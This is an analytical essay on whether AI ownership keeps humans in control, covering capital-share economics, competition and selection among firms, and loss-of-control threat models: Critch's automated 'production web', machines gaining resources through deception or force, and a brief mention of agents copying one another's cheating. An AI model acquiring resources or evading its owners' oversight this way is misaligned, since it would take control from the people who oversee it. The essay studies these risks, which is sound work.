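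The assumption that owners will act alike looks weak because OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and because companies that sell AI want high prices while those that buy it want low ones. A defender of the assumption can reply that business rivals often agree about taxes, trade unions and property law, and that a ruling class needs no more agreement than that. Some rivals also own parts of one another. Google sells its own models but owns part of Anthropic, so it also profits if Anthropic's models succeed.

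But owners who agree about taxes may still be unable to agree to slow AI development, if each would gain by breaking the agreement. They could then dominate everyone else but be unable to restrain one another.

It is also unclear who the owners are. If a teachers' pension fund buys shares in an AI company, the teachers become part owners of machines that might replace them. Freeman (2018), in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, hopes to spread ownership this way, through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a whole country. If everyone had a large and equal stake, everyone would share in the owners' rule.

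Shareholding is nowhere near that equal. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own the great majority of household-held shares. If shares came without control, even an equal distribution would divide only the income. Anthropic tells buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. A teacher whose pension fund holds shares is even further from control, because the fund's managers usually cast the votes.

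The argument is therefore stronger if its conclusion is about the people with effective control rather than owners in general. At Anthropic these are mainly seven founders and a handful of trustees, and at OpenAI they are a small board and a chief executive who reportedly owns no shares. Spreading the shares more widely would make more people rich but would not necessarily give more people control.

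## How income would be divided if machines replaced labour

Whether income from shares could replace wages depends on how evenly people own capital and on the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. In developed countries the capital share has historically been between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100% once machines can do all work.

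### Why more machines have meant higher wages

Capital is everything productive other than labour, such as buildings, trucks and software. Suppose a haulage company has ten trucks and ten drivers. An eleventh truck is almost useless until the company finds another driver. If all haulage companies buy more trucks, they compete for the same drivers, so drivers' pay rises and the income from each truck falls. But if trucks drive themselves, an eleventh truck can earn nearly as much as the tenth, and companies no longer compete for drivers.

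The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily capital can replace labour. In an example from Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, companies use 20% more equipment per worker when wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, so their elasticity is about 2. Capital and labour are gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1.

Economists often use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which gives output Y for any amounts of capital K and labour L:

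Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how important capital is in production. If competition pays each input what one more unit of it would add to output, and k is capital per worker, then:

capital share = ak^((σ−1)/σ) / [ak^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − a]

Suppose a is 0.3 and capital per worker, k, rises from 1 to 100. The capital share starts at 30%. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and the share falls to 0.003/0.703, or about 0.4%. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and the share rises to 3/3.7, or about 81%. If σ is 1, the share stays at 30% however much capital there is.

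| After a 100-fold rise in capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 0.4% | 30% | 81% |
| Output per worker, compared with the start | 1.4 times | 4.0 times | 13.7 times |
| Wage, compared with the start | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 3.7 times |
| Total income from capital, compared with the start | 0.02 times | 4.0 times | 37 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, owners who accumulate capital drive down one another's income, which falls by 98% in total. If it is 2, they grow far richer than workers, but the wage still rises to 3.7 times its starting level, so pay can increase even as labour's share of income falls.

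In this formula, more capital always raises wages, because it treats all capital alike. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates AI, which competes with workers for tasks, from ordinary capital such as buildings, which both use. In its model, more AI lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3. Between those values, more AI raises wages even though labour's share falls.

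### Trammell and Patel's argument

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster. This makes incomes steadily less equal only if capital and labour are gross substitutes, which Piketty thought they had been for centuries. In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

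Several kinds of evidence suggest that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found this to be true at least in the United States. Among countries with similarly advanced technology, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income where there is more capital per worker, as expected if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1. Inventors also concentrate on saving labour. If a country had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1% more productive would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more productive, so inventors would work on the robots instead. Finally, an economy whose machines could multiply without more workers would grow faster with each improvement in technology, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate.

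Piketty's main evidence came from Britain and France, where capital was unusually scarce relative to output in the mid-twentieth century. Capital's share of income also dipped then, although scarcity should have raised it if capital and labour were complements. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and properly accounted for depreciation.

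Under full automation, nearly all income would eventually go to capital. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but no important product would depend on them, so owners could keep adding machines without running short of workers.

The division of income among people would then depend on who owned the capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

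| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Publicly traded shares | Over 0.9 |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computer chips. Company shares would gain much more, and the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%.

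Unequal returns would widen the gap further. If two equal fortunes grow at 7% and 5% a year, the first will be 6.6 times as large as the second after a century. Large investors can afford better advice and can buy into private companies, where much of the early growth in AI occurs. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Today some of the gains from new companies go to founders who started with little, but if AI systems become the entrepreneurs, those gains will go to whoever owns the systems. The biggest fortunes would eventually belong to people who started rich, saved most of their income and took enough risk to grow quickly without going bankrupt.

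Young people would have no wages to save, so their wealth would depend on what their parents left them. A family that spent its inheritance could hardly ever rebuild it.

Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. Over the past 75 years they have grown faster on average than rich countries, because importing machines and know-how made their workers much more productive. This would stop working if the machines no longer needed workers. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own a large part of them in many developing countries.

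The loss might begin well before full automation. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* warns that cheap machine expertise threatens countries such as India and the Philippines, which export office services. If a country rented its machines from abroad, foreigners might also buy up its other assets. In the baseline version of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a foreign owner ends up with the whole capital stock. That result depends on the artificial assumption that the owner can spend its profits only on assets inside the country.

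The argument also assumes that people continue to own and control the machines, and that the law protects property claims of any size. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows if these assumptions hold, but considers them implausible.

### Would labour's share fall to zero?

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will push the elasticity above 1 and raise the capital share, perhaps to 70%. Albrecht considers a share of 100% much harder to reach because it requires either that machines replace people perfectly or that capital grows without limit. Capital grows only while one more machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and make saving more attractive than spending.

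The example with an elasticity of 2 shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose the original capital is worth one year's output. One more unit of capital earns 30% a year at first. This return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 9%. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers want a return of 3%, new capital has to earn 8%. It always earns more than that, so capital grows forever and its share of income approaches 100%. If machines lose 10% of their value each year, new capital has to earn 13%. Accumulation stops at about 28 times the original stock, when capital receives 69% of income.

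Albrecht thinks the most advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value each year, mainly because better models make it obsolete. Rapid progress therefore makes machines more expensive to own, even as it makes them better at replacing workers.

But automation can also raise the weight a, because capital becomes more important in production as machines take over more tasks. If a rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in the example, the minimum return rises from 9% to 36%. That is enough to cover depreciation of 30% and a 3% return for savers, so capital grows without limit again. Nobody can measure these quantities yet, because no economy has replaced human labour with machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* notes that economists even disagree about whether the elasticity for a whole economy is stable.

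Trammell and Patel's conclusion about inequality doesn't depend on capital receiving 100% of income. If 70% of income went to capital and the richest tenth of households owned most of the capital, incomes would still be far less equal than they are now.

Albrecht also writes that labour would become worthless if machines could replace it perfectly. Restrepo (2025) finds instead that if artificial general intelligence made it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, wages would approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the computing power needed to do an accountant's work costs $5 an hour, accountants can earn about $5 an hour. If computing power is scarce and has more valuable uses, they might earn $500. Labour's share of income still approaches zero, because computing power keeps expanding and the number of people doesn't.

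Total labour income could therefore rise or fall for a long time. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the direction depends on how quickly machines displace workers compared with how quickly they make the remaining work more valuable, and on changes in the rest of the economy.

*Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work* adds that intelligence is of limited use without physical work. Even with a perfect architectural design, someone or something still has to lay the bricks. AI is getting cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so machines take over mental tasks first and people move into physical ones, where they may earn more or less than before. This is a good reason to doubt that software alone would drive labour's share of income to zero, but it doesn't apply to Trammell and Patel's final state, in which robots do the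 physical work too.

### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital, or something equivalent, could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a 3% return after tax, they will reduce the number of machines they hold until the return before tax is high enough to leave them 3%. With fewer machines, each worker produces and earns less.

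With a 50% tax on capital income after depreciation, machines would have to earn 6% before tax for savers to get their 3%. If machines lose 10% of their value each year, the capital stock would settle at 9 times its original level instead of 28 times, and wages would be 30% lower than without the tax. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, their income would be about 13% lower. The owners' income would fall by about two-thirds.

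In this example, the tax makes the country more equal but its workers poorer. This helps explain a misunderstanding in the debate. Mowshowitz was puzzled that Albrecht thought redistribution would not help, since it plainly reduces inequality, but Albrecht was concerned with what workers earn.

The result depends on savers refusing returns below 3%. If they accepted less, the owners would bear part of the tax. Albrecht's objection also concerns the decades in which labour still matters. Once wages are a tiny part of income, workers have little to lose from lower wages and much to gain from a share of the tax revenue. Trammell and Patel concede that such a tax would slow growth more than capital taxes do today.

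Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, are more optimistic about compensating workers. They find that under plausible conditions a government could make up workers' losses through taxes that don't distort anyone's decisions, even if machines came to dominate human labour. A tax on land is the usual example, because landowners can't respond by supplying less land.

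Trammell and Patel object that such a tax can't raise more than natural resources earn, or about 5% of income. But if output per worker rose 13.7-fold, as in the table, 5% of output would be nearly as much as all workers earned at the start. That would protect people from poverty but do little to narrow the gap between them and the owners of the machines.

### Abundance, human company and consumption

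Some critics doubt that this gap would matter. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots could satisfy every material desire. He points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later, while food became abundant and much cheaper.

Those farm workers could buy the cheaper food because they found other jobs. People with neither wages nor capital can't buy even very cheap food unless someone gives them money. Mowshowitz makes this point against people who would leave everything to the market, but adds that in such a rich world a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone comfortable.

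Thompson's better argument is that people will keep paying for human work because it is human, and will prefer human lovers, artists and podcast hosts. Thompson also finds it inconsistent to assume that envy would survive abundance but that the desire for human company would not create jobs.

Labour's share of income would depend on how readily people substitute machine-made goods for human work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If people spend a growing part of their income on human work as machine-made goods become cheaper, labour remains scarce and its share could rise. If the owners of machines always spent a tenth of their income on nurses, musicians and teachers, labour would receive at least about a tenth of total income. Trammell and Patel accept that some jobs may always belong to people. Their argument depends only on machine-made alternatives being good enough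 to stop spending from shifting rapidly towards the human versions.

Even a large demand for human work might not support many workers. A single podcast can serve millions of listeners, so podcasting could make a few hosts rich and employ hardly anyone else. Nursing would spread the income more widely, because a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time.

Others argue that economists should measure inequality in consumption, not wealth. By that measure, a shareholder with $100 billion and one with $20 million live equally well if each spends $1 million a year. Mowshowitz attributes this view to the economist Tom Holden and largely agrees, saying that someone with a thousand times as much as today has little reason to mind if others own galaxies. Patel disagrees and thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everybody were rich.

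Consumption is a good measure of how well people live but a poor test of the ownership account, which is about power. The shareholder with $100 billion could buy a newspaper or finance an election campaign at any time. Mowshowitz accepts this as the best argument against ignoring wealth.

### The labour share and wages so far

Workers in US businesses outside farming received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 53.8% for the same quarter of 2025, also a record low at the time, although the Bureau has since revised its data.

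Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of the whole economy's income in the third quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, also reports that domestic corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of income, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

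Hourly compensation still grew by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while output per hour grew by 2.1%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* predicts rising pay and a falling labour share for an elasticity between 1 and about 3, but this combination has other possible explanations.

Much of the decline happened before modern AI. Economists have blamed imports, weaker trade unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of large companies that employ few people. Alphabet earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. Part of the decline comes from accounting, because official figures count the income of many partners in law firms and hedge funds as profit. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis told the Journal that AI could already be contributing by taking over tasks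 that highly paid workers used to do.

Studies of AI's effect on wages disagree. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, and linked their answers to official records up to December 2024. Most employers had adopted chatbots and workers reported benefits, but two years after the launch of ChatGPT, the effect on earnings and hours was indistinguishable from zero. The study rules out effects larger than 2%. It covers chatbots, but not agents that complete whole jobs by themselves.

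*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 US occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable change in employment. The lowest-paid workers lost the most, while the effect on top earners was not significant. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

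Some of this gap may have causes that predate generative AI. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) also found that wages grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, by about 6.5 percentage points on its measure. But the same occupations had already lagged by about 3.9 points between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI existed, so AI could account for at most 2.7 points. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a dissertation published by the research organisation RAND, found no substantial link between exposure to AI and average wages from 2005 to 2023, and found that exposed occupations grew faster than others.

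The clearest sign of change in employment is among young people. Using US payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found a 19% employment gap for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Social Europe notes that the Danish researchers found a similar decline, but that the companies adopting chatbots were not causing it. Some economists suspect the cause is remote work, which makes new employees harder to train.

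Steady employment might be a poor guide to AI's effect. Kettmajer (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"*, describes an October 2026 essay from the DeepMind Institute, which argues that AI lowers pay first and changes the structure of companies only later. Korinek and Stiglitz describe two ways workers could end up unemployed instead. Companies may keep wages above the market level to motivate staff, so pay doesn't fall far enough for everyone to find work. Displaced workers also need time to move to new jobs.

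AI could also make workers' incomes more equal while owners take a larger share of the total. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by around 30% among the less skilled and experienced, according to Social Europe. If pay followed productivity, the pay gap between novices and experts would narrow. But a company whose novices perform almost as well as its experts has less reason to pay for expertise, and its shareholders would keep the savings.

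## Whether competition weakens owners' control

Shareholders who gain at their workers' expense still have to compete with one another. Marx argued that machinery gave mill owners power over their workers, but he also wrote, in the first volume of *Capital*, that competition compels each capitalist to keep expanding just to preserve what he has. A mill owner who spends his profits on a country house will soon face rivals who bought new spindles and can sell yarn more cheaply. Capitalists as a class can therefore dominate everyone else even though each has little choice about what to do with his profits.

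If the owners of AI face the same competitive pressure, both explanations of machine dominance could be partly right, because owners would control the machines while competition determined which owners remained.

### Which firms survive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, reached a similar conclusion without Marx's theory of class. Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profits, but Alchian pointed out that nobody can know in advance which decision will be the most profitable. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol moves to another road, different travellers get through, although nobody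 has changed course.

By the same reasoning, if companies that let machines make most decisions are more profitable, they will become common even if no owner set out to remove people from management. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) applies this argument to the machines' goals. In its scenario, AI-run firms pursue growth and retained earnings, whatever their programmers intended, because economic selection favours firms that do.

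Alchian's theory gives owners more freedom than Marx's does, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if all of them are inefficient. If every company kept its human managers, none would lose business by doing so.

Selection may not favour the firms that serve their owners best. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by the economists Dutta and Radner about firms with unpredictable profits. A firm that pays its owners the most valuable stream of dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that keeps more of its profits is more likely to survive. After a long time, the surviving firms could be ones that paid out less than their owners wanted.

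### Landowners in the Industrial Revolution

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital did not preserve the aristocracy's dominance. The paper responds to people who expect humanity to live off its investments while AI does the work, much as aristocrats once lived off their land. On the eve of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment. Yet within one or two centuries they were at best a minor force, and in many countries they lost power without any violence.

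Part of Millidge's explanation is that land was no longer the most profitable capital. Landowners could in principle have bought a share of everything new, but many industrialists started with a small loan, bought one factory or mine, and reinvested its profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in.

Landowners also didn't know how much rent mill owners could afford. If a field earned a tenant farmer £100 a year above living costs, the landlord knew this and could set the rent at £95. If a mill on the same field would earn £1,000 but the landlord guessed £200, the mill's owner kept at least £800. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own capital in the same way, because human investors won't know how much the agents could have paid them.

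Even small losses to newcomers would compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they have about 37% left after 100 rounds and 5% after 300. Millidge thinks incumbents in the Industrial Revolution probably kept less than half of the new value. If they kept exactly half in each round, their share would fall to about 3% after five rounds.

This calculation assumes that the original owners regain none of what they lose. If the newcomers also lost 1% of their share in each round, perhaps by paying rent to the original owners, the two sides would end up with half each. A bigger weakness is that the industrialists who overtook the landowners were also people, so the historical comparison shows only that one group of human owners can lose to another. For human owners as a whole to lose, the machines would have to be able to keep what the owners lost. Today's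 models own nothing, so when a customer underestimates an AI system, the surplus goes to its developer.

Millidge also points out that shareholders already have trouble controlling managers. If the managers were AI systems that worked too fast for human investors to follow, people might lose control of their companies long before they lost their shares, even if the machines owned nothing.

### The production web

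*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story of how this could happen. Managers buy software that recommends better business decisions, and find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that automate their decisions close deals faster, so the rest have to automate too or fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities start trading mainly with one another, in a network that Critch calls the production web. These companies retire their last human workers on generous terms.

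People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to take the companies to court, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually deplete or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

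Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, until stricter countries relax their rules or become irrelevant. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, in which the leader may change and one person may wander off, but the group still arrives. Fixing or shutting down a single company might therefore change very little.

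The story doesn't fully explain why the shareholders, who also need water, get nothing for their ownership. A company whose AI did exactly what its shareholders wanted could automate just as completely and trade just as fast. Critch's companies don't have such AI, because their real objectives are opaque networks that developers tuned to produce good business results. The disaster therefore requires failed alignment as well as competition. Competition alone could still cause some of the damage, since a company that gains all the profit from draining a river and suffers a thousandth of the harm may drain it even if its machines obey perfectly.

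### The cost of keeping people in charge

How much competition would hurt owners who insist on human control depends on what that control costs. Suppose two owners start with wealth of 100 each and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests everything and leaves all decisions to machines. The second spends some money every year on personal consumption and on people who oversee the machines. The table shows the second owner's share of their combined wealth.

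| Yearly spending by the second owner | Share after 50 years | Share after 100 years | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of wealth | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 at first, rising by 4% a year | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Always 3 | 41% | 41% | 41% |

Suppose two owners each start with wealth of 100 and earn 10% a year, and only one of them spends anything. If that owner spends 3% of their wealth each year, it grows at 7% instead of 10%, and they fall further behind forever. Spending a fixed 3 a year does much less harm. The return on 30 pays for it, and the other 70 grows as fast as the rival's 100, so the owner's share of the total falls toward 70/170, or about 41%.

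Some kinds of human control probably cost a constant fraction of an owner's wealth. If people have to check every large payment, the work grows with the number of payments. Delay has the same effect, because it lowers the return on everything the owner has. If two owners started with equal wealth, and one earned 9% a year instead of 10% because of waiting for human approval, that owner would have about 29% of their combined wealth after a century. Other kinds of control, such as choosing a company's goals and appointing its auditors, may cost about the same however large the company becomes.

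If human direction has a large fixed cost, only rich owners can keep up with fully automated rivals, so ownership becomes more concentrated. For example, a small owner who starts with 20, earns 10% a year and spends 3 a year will run out of money in the twelfth year.

Human oversight might also save owners more than it costs. If unsupervised machines wasted or misused 4% of the first owner's wealth each year, that wealth would grow at only 6% a year. If the second owner's checks prevented the loss, the second owner would have about 62% of the combined wealth after 50 years. Such losses are easy to imagine if agents copy one another's cheating, as Vaid's did. Owners have a strong incentive to remove people from a company only when machines are so reliable that checking them costs more than it saves, or when the checks no longer find anything.

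An owner can get richer even as their share of the wealth falls. The owner whose share drops to 6% after 100 years is by then 868 times as rich as at the start. Millidge thinks almost everyone could live in abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrank towards zero. But shares determine who gets things in fixed supply. If both owners want the same land and are willing to spend all they have, the one with 94% of the wealth will get it.

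### Whether owners can copy the winners

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has set out an argument that owners could keep up. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with other aims control 1%. If those systems find a strategy for gaining influence quickly, people can tell their own AI to follow it with their 99%, and should end up with about 99% of whatever there is to gain. Christiano calls the premise that people can always copy strategies in this way the strategy-stealing assumption. People don't have to decide in advance what they want the resources for, as long as they keep them in a form usable for many purposes.

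Christiano's 2014 essay *Machine intelligence and capital* describes an earlier, simpler version of the idea, in which whoever controls today's resources also controls the new resources they produce. He calls this model naive and "empirically untenable", but argues that machine intelligence would bring the world closer to it.

Strategy-stealing requires that people have aligned AI as capable as any other and that they can survive the strategy they copy. People who threatened to kill everyone with a virus would be threatening themselves, whereas an AI system that made the same threat would not. Owners can also lose by making mistakes. If an AI system defers to an owner who misjudges which resources will matter, it will do worse than a rival system that nobody can overrule. Some people also care mostly about the next few decades, so they would choose to spend wealth they could have kept.

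Trammell and Patel suggest that the most patient owners would not make that choice. They expect some of the rich to put their fortunes in trusts that stop their heirs from spending them. Such owners would also need the right attitude to risk, which Trammell and Patel describe with the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.

Suppose, for example, that an investor can repeatedly stake any part of a fortune, with a 60% chance of winning as much as the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Staking half the fortune each time brings an average gain of 10% per bet, but that average depends on a few extremely lucky investors, and a typical fortune shrinks by about 3% per bet. Under the Kelly rule, the investor would stake a fifth, and a typical fortune would grow by about 2% per bet. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors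 who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually.

Blume and Easley report a similar theorem for whole markets. An investor who saves at least as large a share of their wealth as anyone else, and divides it according to the true probabilities of future events, has the fastest expected growth. If only one investor does this, that investor eventually owns everything, whether it is a person or a machine.

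The theorem is only limited reassurance for owners, because they keep their wealth only if they save as much as their most patient rival. If that rival is a machine that consumes nothing, human owners can keep their wealth only by never consuming any of it, which is close to what Marx said about capitalists. Trammell and Patel also note that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit themselves to a policy.

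The most patient human owners could afford some luxury. If an owner and a rival start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year, but the owner spends 0.1% of their wealth each year and the rival spends nothing, the owner's share of the combined wealth takes about 760 years to fall from half to a third. For someone with $100 billion, 0.1% is $100 million a year. People who spend most of their income would lose their share much sooner, so patience would protect a few dynasties better than it would protect humanity as a whole.

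The theorem also assumes that investors can insure against every possible event. When they can't, competition doesn't always reward good judgement, whether a person's or a machine's. Blume and Easley show that foolishly optimistic investors may then push asset prices so high that sensible investors prefer to spend their money, and gradually disappear from the market.

### When owners can't see what machines are doing

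*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), a paper by two economists, uses a mathematical model to examine how badly things could go if the alignment requirement failed even slightly. In the model, people own all the firms and all the electricity, and machines own nothing. Each machine's software divides the machine's output between consumer goods and new machines, which inherit the same software.

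If buyers can read the software, the market works well, because machines that devote too much of their output to making machines sell for less, so firms use fewer of them and they die out. But if buyers have to judge the software from imperfect signs of its performance, the only stable outcome is that the machines make nothing except more machines and people consume nothing. This is true even if the signs are almost perfect.

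Competition can eliminate large faults but let small ones spread, because small faults are disproportionately hard to detect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose software that diverts an extra 20% of output into new machines spreads 20% faster, but buyers notice often enough to cut its growth by 40%, so it disappears. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the fault, software that diverts an extra 1% spreads 1% faster and loses only 0.1%. It takes over, and then another small fault can add to the first.

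In this model, people lose everything even though they keep their property, which strongly challenges the ownership account. But the result depends on some harsh assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying, and that people could control them with a wider range of contracts. The model also assumes that owners respond only to prices, whereas real owners and their governments would notice the shops emptying. The model is more convincing as an explanation of how owners could gradually lose control without noticing than as a forecast of the eventual outcome.

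### How machines could come to control resources

The economist Anton Korinek drops the assumption that people own everything. In what Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes him as calling "an evolutionary view of humanity and AI", humans and machines are both entities that use up resources, supply work, and grow in number if they get more than they need. A simple version of the model, from Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives total output as:

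Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m measure their productivity. The number α, between 0 and 1, reflects how important T is.

Suppose people own all the land. If machines are productive enough to be worth running, they multiply until an extra machine produces only enough to pay for its own upkeep. The machines have nothing left over, and people receive the value of their own work plus all the rent. Korinek observes that we could equally say that people own the machines or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". In the model, owning the land protects people, whether or not they also own the machines.

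If machines gain a share of the rent, they can use it to multiply further. As they become more productive, human numbers eventually dwindle towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People keep all the scarce resources, because machines have no property rights.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that people need to live.
- Machines need something that only human labour can provide.

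The second condition looks doubtful, since people and machines both need energy. The third would fail under full automation, which leaves the first.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists several ways machines could come to hold resources. Machines that start with some property could legally acquire more by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also get resources by outwitting people or by force. A computer virus already uses other people's computers without any legal right to them. The legal route requires an owner that courts recognise, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes one possible owner, a corporation controlled by AI systems. The corporation's resources would grow if the systems did well, and the systems could no longer pursue their goals if its money ran out.

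Korinek sees large technology companies as an early form of this. They absorb ever more resources to improve themselves, including $20 billion for server farms in 2018, according to Darden School of Business, and their shareholders have little control. But those in control are mostly founders and managers who expect the servers to make money. We would see heavy investment under either explanation, so it is weak evidence that machines are gaining resources for themselves.

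### Whether property would last

All of these calculations assume that people will keep what they own today unless they sell it or lose it in fair competition. Zvi Mowshowitz doubted this part of Trammell and Patel's argument and collected replies from other critics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked why a superintelligent machine would care about human property law. He compared relying on that law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. The objection is fair if the machine has its own aims and is strong enough to ignore the police. It applies less to Trammell and Patel's scenario, in which machines remain under human control and could enforce their owners' claims.

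Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, mocked the belief that private property will always be "sacred and human" as a second stage of denial, after the belief that human labour will always be valuable. He also argues, and Mowshowitz agrees, that as humanity's share of capital falls towards zero, so does its share of the capacity for violence. People would then be unable to back their claims with threats, and would lose control of the state that enforces property law. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a related concern from Korinek and Stiglitz, who considered the possibility that people might become too weak to defend their property rights.

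Mowshowitz adds a dilemma about whether AI systems should be able to own things. If they can't, they will find it hard to do business, and property law will fit the economy badly. If they can, he expects them to end up with all the capital, because they will be the best investors. When a reader raised the same worry, one of the writers behind *AI Rights for Human Safety* replied that much depends on whether people keep at least a comparative advantage over machines in producing something.

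AI systems might respect human property even if they were strong enough to take it, because machines that trade with one another need rules about who owns what. If the strongest ones seized people's property, weaker ones might expect to be next and would shift resources from trade to defence. Mowshowitz cites Guive Assadi, who suggests that giving AI systems property would give them a stake in the legal system. New owners can also make existing ones richer through trade and invention, so sharing an economy with machines need not make people poorer.

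This argument works best if AI systems differ greatly in strength, because most of them would then want protection from the strongest. Newer models would keep overtaking older ones, so even the strongest system could expect to need the same protection later. The argument also gets stronger as people's share of the economy shrinks. If people owned only 6%, machines would gain little by seizing it, unless that 6% included most of the best land on Earth.

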